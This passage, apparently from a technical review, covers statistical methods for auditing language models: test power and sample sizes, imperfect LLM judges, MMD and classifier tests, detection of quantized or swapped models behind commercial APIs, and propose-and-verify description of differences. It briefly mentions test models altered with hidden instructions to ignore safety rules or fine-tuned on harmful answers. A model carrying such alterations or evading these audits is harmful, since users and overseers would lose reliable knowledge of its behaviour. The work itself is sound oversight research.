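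The formula's coin-toss assumption is correct if chance decides how many held-out replies come from each model. The rule almost always answers "base model", so its score then depends mostly on how many base replies the held-out data contains. Fixing equal numbers from both models removes this noise. The accuracy then equals one half plus half the observed gap in harmful advice, so it contains the same information as the count. With a permutation p-value, the accuracy test needs no more replies than the count does, so the tenfold penalty comes from the binomial threshold, not from using a classifier.

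### A judge that makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that somebody can recognize harmful advice without error. In practice the judge is usually another language model. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a relation that we can write as

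observed rate = false alarm rate + (sensitivity − false alarm rate) × true rate

A judge with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 5.75% of the base model's replies and 5% + 0.75 × 4% = 8% of the modified model's. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.25, and the sum of the variance terms rises from 0.0483 to 0.1278. The test then needs 6.18 × 0.1278/0.0225², or about 1,560, replies from each model, nearly five times as many as with a perfect judge.

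False alarms increase the number of replies needed more than missed cases do, because harmless replies are so common. Out of 1,000 replies from the modified model, the judge flags 80, and 48 of those are harmless. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would reduce the number of replies needed to about 630, while raising the sensitivity to 100% would only reduce it to about 1,040. For rare behaviors, a team should therefore choose a judge that seldom raises false alarms, even if it misses some cases.

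If we know the judge's error rates, we can solve the equation for the true rates and recover 1% and 4%. This removes the bias but doesn't restore the power, since dividing by 0.75 enlarges the noise and the gap by the same factor. We usually have to estimate the error rates from replies that people have labeled, which adds uncertainty. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge has 90% sensitivity and a 30% false alarm rate. Even with unlimited judged replies, getting a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points for a single model's rate takes about 200 labeled ones.

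A test of whether the rates differ at all needs no such correction, provided the judge has the same error rates on both models. If the error rates differ, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose the judge raises false alarms on 5% of the base model's long harmless replies but only 2% of the modified model's short ones. It then flags 5.75% of the base model's replies and 5.12% of the modified model's, so the more dangerous model looks safer. Collecting more replies would not correct this error, and would make the wrong result more likely to be statistically significant.

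Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two judges marked answers to biology questions from two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler summarizes a judge's quality as sensitivity minus false alarm rate, which is 0.75 for the judge in our example. One judge scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the other scored 0.18 and 0.53. Applying the same correction to both models could produce a confident estimate that puts the wrong model ahead. Fiedler recommends first measuring the judge's quality separately on each model, which requires people to label replies from both.

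### Fifty hypotheses instead of one

The proposer, the language model that writes the hypotheses, usually produces many hypotheses. If we test 50 false hypotheses at the 5% level, we expect 2.5 false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 92%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of hypotheses, so each one has to pass at 0.1%. The chance of any false positive is at most the sum of the 50 individual chances, which is again 5%. The threshold rises from 1.645 standard errors to 3.090, and the first factor in the sample-size formula becomes (3.090 + 0.842)² = 15.46 instead of 6.18. Every requirement therefore grows by a factor of 2.5:

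| Test for the rise from 1% to 4% | Replies needed from each model |
|---|---|
| One hypothesis, perfect judge | 332 |
| One hypothesis, judge with 80% sensitivity and 5% false alarms | 1,560 |
| 50 hypotheses, perfect judge | 830 |
| 50 hypotheses, judge with 80% sensitivity and 5% false alarms | 3,900 |
| Accuracy of the best rule on harmful advice, binomial threshold | 3,430 |

Testing more hypotheses requires few additional replies, because the same replies can be used for every hypothesis and the threshold grows slowly with the number of hypotheses. With a perfect judge, going from 50 to 1,000 hypotheses raises the number of replies needed from 830 to about 1,200. However, the judge has to answer each question about each reply, so testing 50 hypotheses on 3,900 replies from each model takes 390,000 judgments.

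Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when hypotheses overlap, as "gives riskier financial advice" and "recommends speculative investments" do. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* notes that the correction can be too conservative because it ignores dependence between tests. Procedures that control the false discovery rate are less strict, but they allow some of the reported findings to be false.

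### The cost of finding the right hypothesis

All these figures assume that the right hypothesis is on the list. To put it there, the proposer has to read some replies, and those replies can't be used for the test. Someone who searches a sample for differences will usually find some that arose by chance, and these will look as convincing as real ones if we check them on the same sample.

If the proposer reads 20 replies from the modified model, there is a 44% chance that none of them contains harmful advice. Even if it reads 100 replies, it will probably describe their length instead, just as a classifier would detect length first.

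The probability that the audit succeeds is the probability of proposing the right hypothesis multiplied by the power of the test. If the proposer finds the right hypothesis half the time and the test has 80% power, the audit detects the harmful advice 40% of the time. Using more replies in the test could raise this to at most 50%. Beyond some point, it is better to use extra replies in the search for hypotheses, or to give the proposer a list of behaviors that would matter.

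A more specific hypothesis can also reduce the number of replies needed. Suppose again that the harm is confined to questions about money, which make up a tenth of the prompt bank, and that the rate of harmful advice on those questions rose from 1% to 31%. An exact test of "gives harmful advice about money" needs about 22 money questions per model for 80% power. About 220 questions drawn at random from the bank would include that many, which is still fewer than the general hypothesis requires. But there are many more specific hypotheses than general ones, so the right one is harder to find.

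### Letting the test choose its feature

Some statisticians have tried to avoid this separate search by building tests that also select a readable feature. Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues (2016) developed such a version of the mean embedding test in *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power*. The test picks one or a few points, called test locations, and compares how similar the two samples are to each of them, whereas MMD compares all pairs of replies.

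With a single location v, we pair each reply from the base model with one from the modified model and let zᵢ = k(uᵢ, v) − k(yᵢ, v) be the difference in their similarity to v. The statistic is

λ = n × (mean of z)² / (variance of z)

If the models behave alike and n is large, λ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time. With J locations, the variance becomes a matrix that accounts for the correlations between them, and the distribution has J degrees of freedom.

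The procedure has three steps:

1. Split the data into two halves.
2. On the first half, move the location and adjust the width of the kernel in small steps so that λ becomes as large as possible.
3. On the second half, compute λ with these settings and compare it with the threshold.

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove a lower bound on the test's power that, for large samples, rises with the true value of λ, so they maximize λ and not just the gap. Suppose one location has an average gap of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and another has an average gap of 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 200 pairs, λ is 8 for the first and 5.1 for the second, so the first location is better even though its gap is smaller.

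If we replace the similarity to v with the answer to "does this reply contain harmful advice?", the true λ is n × 0.0009/0.0483. At 332 replies it equals 6.18, the factor we used to calculate that sample size. Maximizing λ therefore means looking for the feature that needs the fewest replies. We need the second half of the data because choosing v to maximize λ on the first half makes λ large there, whether or not the models differ.

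### What the chosen features looked like

Jitkrittum and colleagues tried the test on papers from a machine learning conference. They described each paper by how strongly it featured each of 2,000 randomly selected nouns, used a single location, and set the significance level at 1%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab later reused this task to compare classifier and kernel tests.

| Fields compared | Papers per sample in the test | Power, optimized location | Power, random location | Power, full MMD |
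|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference and deep learning | 216 | 95.4% | 3.4% | 90.6% |
| Bayesian inference and learning theory | 138 | 99.0% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Bayesian inference and neuroscience | 394 | 100% | 30.0% | 95.2% |
| Learning theory and deep learning | 149 | 95.6% | 5.2% | 87.6% |
| Learning theory and neuroscience | 146 | 96.0% | 57.2% | 100% |

Comparing the papers at one well-chosen point lost little power, and this test beat the full MMD test on three of the five pairs. Testing at a random point was often nearly useless.

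To interpret the locations, Jitkrittum and colleagues counted which words most often had the largest values over 500 repetitions. For Bayesian inference and neuroscience, the top words included "spike", "markov" and "cortex", which describe the two fields. The list for learning theory and neuroscience began with the word stems "polici", "interconnect", "hardwar" and "decay". I doubt many readers could guess the fields from these. The test still had 96% power, so a feature can separate two samples well without explaining much.

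When both samples contained papers on Bayesian inference, the procedure also returned ten words, including "collabor", "traffic" and "permut". There was no difference to find, so every rejection was a false positive. The test rejected the null hypothesis in 1.2% of repetitions, close to its 1% significance level. The search always produces a list, so the list is evidence of a difference only if the test on the second half rejects the null hypothesis.

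The test also distinguished photographs of 70 amateur actors with happy, neutral or surprised faces from photographs with afraid, angry or disgusted ones. With 201 pictures in each sample, it had 99.8% power, compared with 100% for MMD and 65.6% for a random location. The average location emphasized the nose, upper lip and smile lines.

In both cases a person can interpret the location because each of its coordinates corresponds to a word or a pixel. The coordinates of a text embedding have no meaning a person can read. A location among embeddings could give a powerful test for a difference between two language models, but someone would still have to read the replies near it and describe the difference.

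### Selecting variables

*Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison* (Mitsuzawa, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2023) identifies variables, rather than points, that distinguish two samples. A variable could be the length of a reply or the number of warnings in it.

They first define the discriminating variables as those that remain after removing the largest group of variables that has the same distribution in both samples and is independent of all the others. They prove that this set is unique. In the cooking example, the verb and the noun each have the same distribution in both models, so a method that checks one variable at a time would miss them. But they depend on each other, so neither can be removed and both count as discriminating.

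To find the set, Mitsuzawa and colleagues give each variable a weight in the kernel. They choose weights that make the estimated MMD² large relative to its standard deviation, and they penalize the sum of the weights to push most of them towards zero. Without this penalty, a variable that never changes can keep its starting weight, because that weight doesn't affect the test.

The strength of the penalty sets a trade-off between recall, the share of discriminating variables that the method selects, and precision, the share of selected variables that are discriminating. Neither is known in a real audit, so the method uses a proxy for each. It looks for a penalty that gives high estimated power on held-out data, which suggests good recall, and a p-value below 5% in a separate permutation test on the selected variables, which suggests good precision. Because this p-value helps to choose the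 penalty, a final test should use new data.

Mitsuzawa and colleagues ran simulations with 200 observations per sample and 20 variables, two of which distinguished the samples. The method found these variables when they differed only in how they were correlated. A competing method that looked at each variable separately found neither, even though it was given the number to select. More data was needed when only the shape of the distributions differed, and not their means or variances. In that case, a version that averages over many data splits and penalties needed about 600 observations to reach an F score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.87, while a simpler version needed 1,200.

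Mitsuzawa and colleagues leave open whether a test on the selected variables has more power than the same test on all of them. The calculations above suggest that it would if the right variables were selected, but selecting them uses data that could have gone to the test.

### Explaining a powerful test afterwards

Another option is to run the most powerful test available and then work out what made it reject. Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues do this in *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) for a test that compares the average embeddings of two sets of images. They score each image by how much the test statistic falls when that image alone is removed. In a trial with 200 squares in one group and 40 squares and 160 ellipses in the other, the ellipses mostly had positive scores and the squares in the mixed group mostly had negative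 ones, as they should.

For language models, the same method would rank replies by how much they contribute to the difference, and a person or a proposer could read the top-ranked ones first. The ranking alone doesn't show that the difference is real. Javanbakhat and colleagues removed the highest-scoring images as a check and found that the p-value rose, but removing the observations that contribute most to a statistic tends to lower that statistic even when the two groups come from the same distribution.

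The local test in *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* gives a p-value for each point where the samples might differ. It estimates the probability that a reply at that point came from the modified model and tests whether this differs from the modified model's overall share of the replies. High dimensionality is again a problem. Halving the smallest squared difference that the test can reliably detect takes about 64 times as much data in 10 dimensions, compared with less than three times as much in one dimension.

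### When readability costs power

Which test is better for the email assistant depends on what we want to detect. If length alone identifies the right model 95% of the time, a classifier test with eight held-out replies has 94% power to show that the models differ. No test of harmful advice can match that. But the classifier test detects the change in length, so counting replies with harmful advice is the better way to detect the rise in harmful advice.

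If a change is concentrated in one feature that someone can name, testing that feature alone is both easier to interpret and more powerful than testing all features together. In simulations for *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* with 20 observations per sample, the means differed by two standard deviations in one of 400 dimensions. The MMD test had 36% power and a random forest test had 50%. A test of the right dimension alone would have almost 100% power.

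The opposite happened when the means differed by only 0.2 standard deviations in each of 200 dimensions. MMD had 94% power in this case, while a one-sided test of any single dimension would have about 16%. A description that covers only one of many small changes therefore loses most of the evidence.

Even then, a readable test can do well if the small changes have something in common. In that simulation all 200 means moved in the same direction, so a test of their overall average would have almost 100% power. A change in tone might similarly consist of slight shifts in hundreds of words, which a reader would sum up as "more formal". A readable test loses the most power when the small changes are unrelated, or when only the combinations of features have changed and no short sentence describes them.

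## Experiments on detecting a change in a model

To find out how well a test works, researchers change a model themselves and count how often the test rejects the null hypothesis. Most of these experiments come from work on auditing commercial services, so many of the changes are forms of quantization, which saves money by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. Several experiments also cover fine-tuning.

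### Detection from 250 replies

Gao and colleagues started with five open models of 7 to 70 billion weights and made four altered versions of each. Three versions stored each weight in 16, 8 or 4 bits instead of 32. The fourth added a watermark, which favors certain tokens so that software can later recognize the text. The prompts were 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages, each 100 characters long. Every model continued each snippet ten times on average, at temperature 1 and for up to 50 tokens.

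With these 250 replies from each model and a significance level of 5%, the MMD test with the Hamming kernel had a median power of 77.4%, but its power varied widely. The test did well against the watermark and the 8-bit and 4-bit versions, but had much lower power against the 16-bit version, which behaves almost exactly like the original.

For the fine-tuning experiment, the researchers trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or computer code, with a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). After one pass through the examples, which took only 42 updates, the test already had more than 50% power on the Wikipedia prompts. Training on Wikipedia text was easier to detect than training on code, as one would expect.

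Customers of a service usually receive text rather than tokens, so Gao and colleagues also ran the test on characters. This lowered its power to detect quantization and watermarks, but it still had 100% power for every swap between unrelated models. Swaps within the Llama family were harder to detect, with 75% power for the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

### One reply per prompt

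A customer who suspects a service of altering an open model can download the original and run it at home. Replies from the service cost money, while replies from the local copy are nearly free. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, exploit this difference:

1. Send each prompt to the service once and to the local copy 100 times.
2. Score every reply by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its tokens stand, averaging the logarithms of their positions.
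3. Record where the service's reply ranks among the 100 local ones.
4. Repeat for 100 prompts and test whether the ranks are spread evenly.

If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land at any rank. A service whose replies keep landing near the top or the bottom is running something else.

Zhu and colleagues assumed that a dishonest provider might answer only some requests with the altered model. They measured power at every share of such requests from 0% to 100% and took the average. No test can get a perfect score, because none can detect a share close to zero. A useless test scores about 5%. Both tests in the table used 100 replies from the service.

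| Change | Average power, rank test | Average power, MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights (three models) | 39–64% | 21–63% |
| 8-bit weights (three models) | 5–13% | 4–16% |
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules (two models) | 86–90% | 75–82% |

They also fine-tuned two models on 500 examples of either ordinary instructions or harmful questions and answers. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The rank test detected the change within the first epoch, after about 16 updates, and had higher average power than MMD for both models and both kinds of data.

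### One token

A single sampled token gives little information about the underlying probability. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of some first word from 50% to 51%. We would need about 31,000 replies from each model to detect the rise with 80% power, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for harmful advice. If the service reports the probability itself, a few requests are enough.

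*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses this shortcut. The method sends the letter "x" ten times, each time asking for one token in reply and the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Most services that offer log-probabilities return them for between 5 and 20 tokens. The values fluctuate slightly between requests, so the method averages them for each token. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two models' averages.

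The paper compares methods on a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a model, from barely changed to ruined. Some versions are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others have random noise added to their weights or some weights removed. Applying this to five models of up to 8 billion weights gave 290 versions to detect.

The score is the AUC, which here is the probability that the test statistic is higher for an altered model than for a repeat comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

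| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD on 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Costs are based on the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Log-probability tracking is about a thousand times cheaper than MMD and clearly more accurate. Its accuracy advantage over the algebra questions is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 for tracking, 0.802 to 0.944 for the algebra questions). When the change consisted of removing weights, MMD reached an AUC of 0.9 only after half of them were removed, while tracking reached it with less than a thousandth removed.

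MMD looks much weaker here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the changes are much smaller. Each of their 42 updates used about 24 examples, while a TinyChange update uses one. The TinyChange conversations also came from GPT-4, whose replies resemble what these models would have written without the update.

LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect on TinyChange, although Zhu and colleagues detected it easily. The size of the change again explains the difference. One LoRA step on TinyChange moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning did. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times higher and 32 examples per update.

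However, log-probabilities are often unavailable. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints (model-provider pairs) that responded returned them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from the output text alone by choosing the prompts carefully.

They look for prompts at which two first tokens are tied for the highest score. If the scores differ by δ, and no other token is in contention, the leading token has probability

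1 / (1 + e^(−δ/T))

at temperature T. With an exact tie, each token comes up half the time at any temperature. Now suppose a small change to the model puts one token ahead by 0.01. At T = 1 its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At T = 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at T = 0.001 to 99.995%. A prompt that used to produce two different answers now produces one. If one token had been well ahead to begin with, the low temperature would have hidden the change completely.

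Exact ties should be very rare, but rounding and variation between runs create enough of them. Chauvin and colleagues ran 20,000 very short prompts on each of nine open models, three times each at temperature zero, and kept the prompts that gave more than one answer, which left between 105 and 1,182 per model. They then collected 50 reference replies to each of five of these prompts, and each later check needed only three more replies per prompt.

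On a version of TinyChange with these nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. At that budget, the best alternative that uses only text, MMD at temperature zero, reached 0.61, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, the method's AUC was still 0.87.

| Test | What the tester needs | Size of one check |
|---|---|---|
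| MMD | Text from both models | About 250 replies from each |
| Rank test | Text from the service and a local copy of the original | 100 replies from the service, 10,000 from the copy |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of the first token | 10 one-token replies |
| Tied prompts | Text, control of the temperature, and a search for ties beforehand | 15 one-token replies |

A developer who has fine-tuned a model has the weights of both versions and can use any of these tests.

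### What the tests found in commercial services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested nine companies' endpoints, 31 in total, each supposedly serving one of four Llama models. A provider might reasonably store the weights with either 32 or 16 bits, so an endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of both versions. They used a significance level of 1%, repeated each test on ten samples, and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the tests rejected the null hypothesis, so chance alone would very rarely produce a failure.

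Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity's failed on every model and every set of prompts. Its version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 differed from Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. When asked to continue a text about a book of film interviews, the original model gave varying publishers and dates, while all three printed replies from Perplexity had "New York: St. Martin's Press, 1988". A lower temperature would produce this kind of repetition and may explain Perplexity's failures, although Gao and colleagues had requested temperature 1 everywhere.

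Passing the test didn't mean that a provider had left the model alone. Together.ai, one of only two providers that disclosed changes likely to affect the output, said that it used quantization, and it passed every test. (One of the paper's authors, Percy Liang, co-founded the company. The paper says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

Repeated checks can also show when a service changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports on 189 endpoints queried every hour for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability.

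Nobody has confirmed these 37 changes. The authors asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't answer and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The authors flagged a change when the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. This rule is strict, but it gives no p-value, and its false positive rate is unknown.

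Chauvin and colleagues, who had slightly more success, followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A second notice from the same company may explain two more changes at other providers.

### The same test with much lower power

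Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found MMD much less effective. Their design was almost the same as Gao and colleagues', with 25 Wikipedia prompts, 50-token replies, temperature 1 and a 5% significance level. For smaller models with 8-bit weights, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the same as rejecting at random. It did better on larger models, but only while most replies came from the altered version. When the provider used that version for 20% of requests, power fell to about 5%.

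The drop at 20% follows from the definition of MMD. If a share q of the replies comes from the altered model, the average features move a fraction q of the way towards the altered model's average. MMD² is a squared distance, so it shrinks to q² times its full value. At 20%, it is only 4% of its full value, and the test needs roughly 25 times as many replies. Gao and colleagues did not have this problem because every reply in their altered samples came from the altered model.

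The same arithmetic applies to a fine-tuned model that misbehaves only occasionally. Suppose 3% of the email assistant's replies now contained harmful advice in place of harmless advice, and the rest were unchanged. MMD² would be 0.0009 times what it would be if every reply had changed in this way. If the same harmful replies were concentrated in a tenth of the prompts, 30% of the replies to those prompts would be harmful, and the overall MMD² would be ten times larger but still tiny.

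Part of the remaining disagreement comes from how the two papers summarize their results. The 77.4% is a median over several kinds of change, including a watermark, whereas Cai and colleagues used only 8-bit weights. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Gao and colleagues also report good power against 8-bit weights. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that power also depends on the model. With 8-bit weights, the average power of MMD was 16% for a Llama model and 4% for a Gemma model. Both figures would be low in any case, because their test used fewer and shorter replies at a lower temperature. I would not use 77.4% to plan the sample size for a new model or a new kind of change.

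Classifiers did no better at detecting quantization. Cai and colleagues trained them to distinguish four models from their quantized versions, using 10,000 replies from each version for training and another 1,000 from each for testing. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%. With 2,000 test replies per model, rejecting the null hypothesis at the 5% level would have required an accuracy of about 51.8%.

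### Different outputs from the same weights

A test can also reject when the weights are identical. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with the temperature at zero and compared the replies with those of a local copy of the model. The replies never matched exactly. They also found that changing the type of GPU or the software that runs the model shifted the log-probabilities of early tokens.

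*EigenAI* (2026) reports that, with software designed to add numbers in a fixed order, a model gave identical outputs every time on GPUs of the same type, but no outputs matched between Nvidia's A100 and H100. Rounding errors mostly affect choices between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, as *Same Model, Different People* (2026) also notes, so a change of hardware most easily disturbs the tied prompts of Chauvin and colleagues.

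Cai and colleagues conclude that the MMD test is not fully trustworthy because differences in software can cause false rejections. Their evidence is rather indirect. They cite the large distances that Gao and colleagues measured between copies of the same model, including a copy at Together.ai, but Together.ai passed all the tests in that audit. A controlled experiment would run the same weights on two software packages and count the rejections.

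Zhu and colleagues came closer to this by comparing each of three models with itself on another type of GPU, at a 5% significance level. MMD rejected in 8% to 14% of trials and the rank test in 6% to 9%. These rates are too high for a 5% test, but far below those for most of the commercial endpoints they tested.

A much larger false alarm occurred when one service left out the space at the start of each reply, which made MMD reject in every trial. The Hamming kernel compares characters position by position, so a missing first character shifts all the others out of alignment. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21%. The rank test's rate had been 19% even with the space missing.

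Honest providers may also lower the temperature, penalize repeated words, or add their own standing instructions. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that an audit should accept all such choices and flag only a swapped model. They ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations and set the threshold high enough to limit false alarms to about 5% under each.

This made the tests far less powerful. With 200 requests, neither MMD nor the rank test ever detected a provider that used a cheaper model for 10% of its replies. Mei and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten replies per prompt, as in the original design, in case the setup had put MMD at a disadvantage. MMD's power was still zero, even with 25% of the replies swapped.

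Their own test looks for individual replies that don't fit the genuine model. It calculates how improbable each reply is under that model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the replies that remain extreme. The tester needs the genuine model's weights but only text from the service. Against the main substitute for each of two models, the test detected 10% substitution with a power between 33% and 100%, and it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. The results depended heavily on which settings were listed as acceptable. When the list left out repetition penalties, the test flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits.

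A tester who can also control the random numbers can remove most of the sampling noise. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and the tester draw tokens with the same random seed, so an honest provider's tokens should match the tester's, and in practice over 98% do. The method detected 4-bit weights from 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999. But when the acceptable configurations included two types of GPU, it became hard to distinguish one of the two models tested from a copy running at temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0.

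Some differences in software are harmful. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so that Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. The bug went undetected for weeks, and customers had good reason to want an alarm even though the weights hadn't changed. A developer who compares a base model with a modified one can run both on the same hardware, with the same software and settings, so that these differences aren't mistaken for effects of fine-tuning.

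### What gives a model away

Classifiers failed on quantized models, but they are very good at telling different models apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 replies from each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

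Related models were harder to separate. The classifier distinguished four sizes of the same Qwen model with 59.8% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. Sampling settings were even harder to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues varied a single model's temperature over five values, the classifier identified the right temperature 37.9% of the time. But it could tell a Qwen model from its instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy. Instruction tuning changes how a model writes, while storing the weights with fewer bits mostly does not.

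To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues removed parts of the text and trained it again:

| What remained of the chatbots' replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 97.1% |
| Words in order, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists | 73.1% |
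| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Most of the signal is in the choice of words, since scrambling their order lowers accuracy so little. A much simpler classifier that used only the frequencies of single words and word pairs still reached 85.5%. Its most useful features included "certainly" and "such as" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. An earlier paper, *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024), had similar success with short sequences of words, letters and parts of speech. It also found that fine-tuning a model for chat altered these patterns.

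Style alone cannot explain the classifier's accuracy, because it stays above 90% after paraphrasing or translation replaces most of the original wording. The chatbots' replies probably also differ in what they include and in what order. But a paraphrase or translation can preserve a reply's length and layout, so these results don't prove that the classifier picked up differences in meaning. The summaries are better evidence for that, and accuracy on them fell to 58.1%, still almost three times the accuracy of guessing.

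Telling the models to write differently lowered the classifier's accuracy only slightly. For four smaller open models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the prompt asked for at most 100 words in one paragraph, and to 91.4% when it asked for plain text. A developer who removes an obvious difference, such as length, should therefore expect a classifier to find another.

Fine-tuning can also copy a style from one model to another. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen model on replies from Llama and another on replies from Gemma, and a classifier told the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. When they trained Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. If a company fine-tunes its assistant on another model's text, a classifier will probably detect that model's habits before it detects any change in the safety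 of the assistant's advice.

### Sensitivity and behavior

Gao and colleagues also compared the MMD between pairs of Llama endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on a set of programming problems. The two were related, but MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. Some pairs had a large MMD but nearly equal accuracy because both endpoints failed almost every problem, one with faulty code and the other with gibberish.

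The rank test of Zhu and colleagues reacted to ordinary and harmful training data alike, with no indication of which model had become dangerous.

The cheapest and most sensitive methods also leave the least evidence of what changed. An MMD test gives a developer 500 replies to search for a pattern, such as Perplexity's repeated publisher, while log-probability tracking gives only a list of numbers for the token that follows "x". Tracking could therefore raise an alarm over a trivial change. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, and the authors suspect a superficial change to the way the service converts tokens into text. The method could also miss a change that customers would notice. The authors note that a provider could shorten replies by making the token that ends a reply more likely, which might not affect the first token.

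A team that has just fine-tuned a model already knows the model has changed, so a test that usually detects a change after one update on one conversation is of little use to them.

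## Experiments on describing differences in words

Several methods describe in plain sentences how a model has changed. They collect replies from both versions, look for a difference that seems to distinguish them, describe it, and have a judge check whether the description holds on more replies. The methods differ mainly in how they choose which differences to describe.

### Propose and verify

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, developed this approach for any two groups of texts, with GPT-3 as the proposer. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so it saw just five texts from each group. The method makes up for this by guessing many times and checking the guesses on more data:

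1. Train a classifier to tell the groups apart, and use it to pick out texts that are typical of their group.
2. Show the proposer five texts from each group and have it complete the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Cut it off at the first comma or period, so that it makes only one claim.
3. Repeat this with different texts until there are 60 hypotheses.
4. Draw 400 random pairs with one text from each group. For each hypothesis, ask a judge whether it is truer of the first text than of the second, then swap the texts and ask again.
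5. Rank the hypotheses by how reliably the judge's answers identify the right text, and report the top five.

The score in the last step is a kind of AUC, the probability that the hypothesis is truer of a random text from one group than of a random text from the other.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 54 pairs of text collections whose difference people had already described. They counted a success if at least one of the five reported hypotheses meant the same or nearly the same as a human description.

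| Version of the method | Successes |
|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, no judge | 7% |
| Smaller GPT-3, with a judge | 31% |
| Smaller GPT-3, fine-tuned to propose hypotheses, with a judge | 61% |
| Largest GPT-3, fine-tuned to propose hypotheses, with a judge | 76% |

Adding a judge quadrupled the success rate without any change to the proposer. Even after fine-tuning, the proposer sometimes wrote hypotheses that were unrelated to the texts or fitted only one of them, and the judge helped to filter these out.

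Each of these 54 tasks had one main difference to find, but fine-tuning usually changes several things at once. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore let the user tell the proposer what they want to learn. To measure the benefit, they created 300 artificial problems with two differences each. For example, the first group of texts might be all in English and mostly about sports, and the second all in French and mostly about art. If the user asks about topics, "is in English" is true but doesn't answer the question. The email assistant's shorter replies are the same kind of distraction.

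| Proposer | Goal and judge | Judge only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

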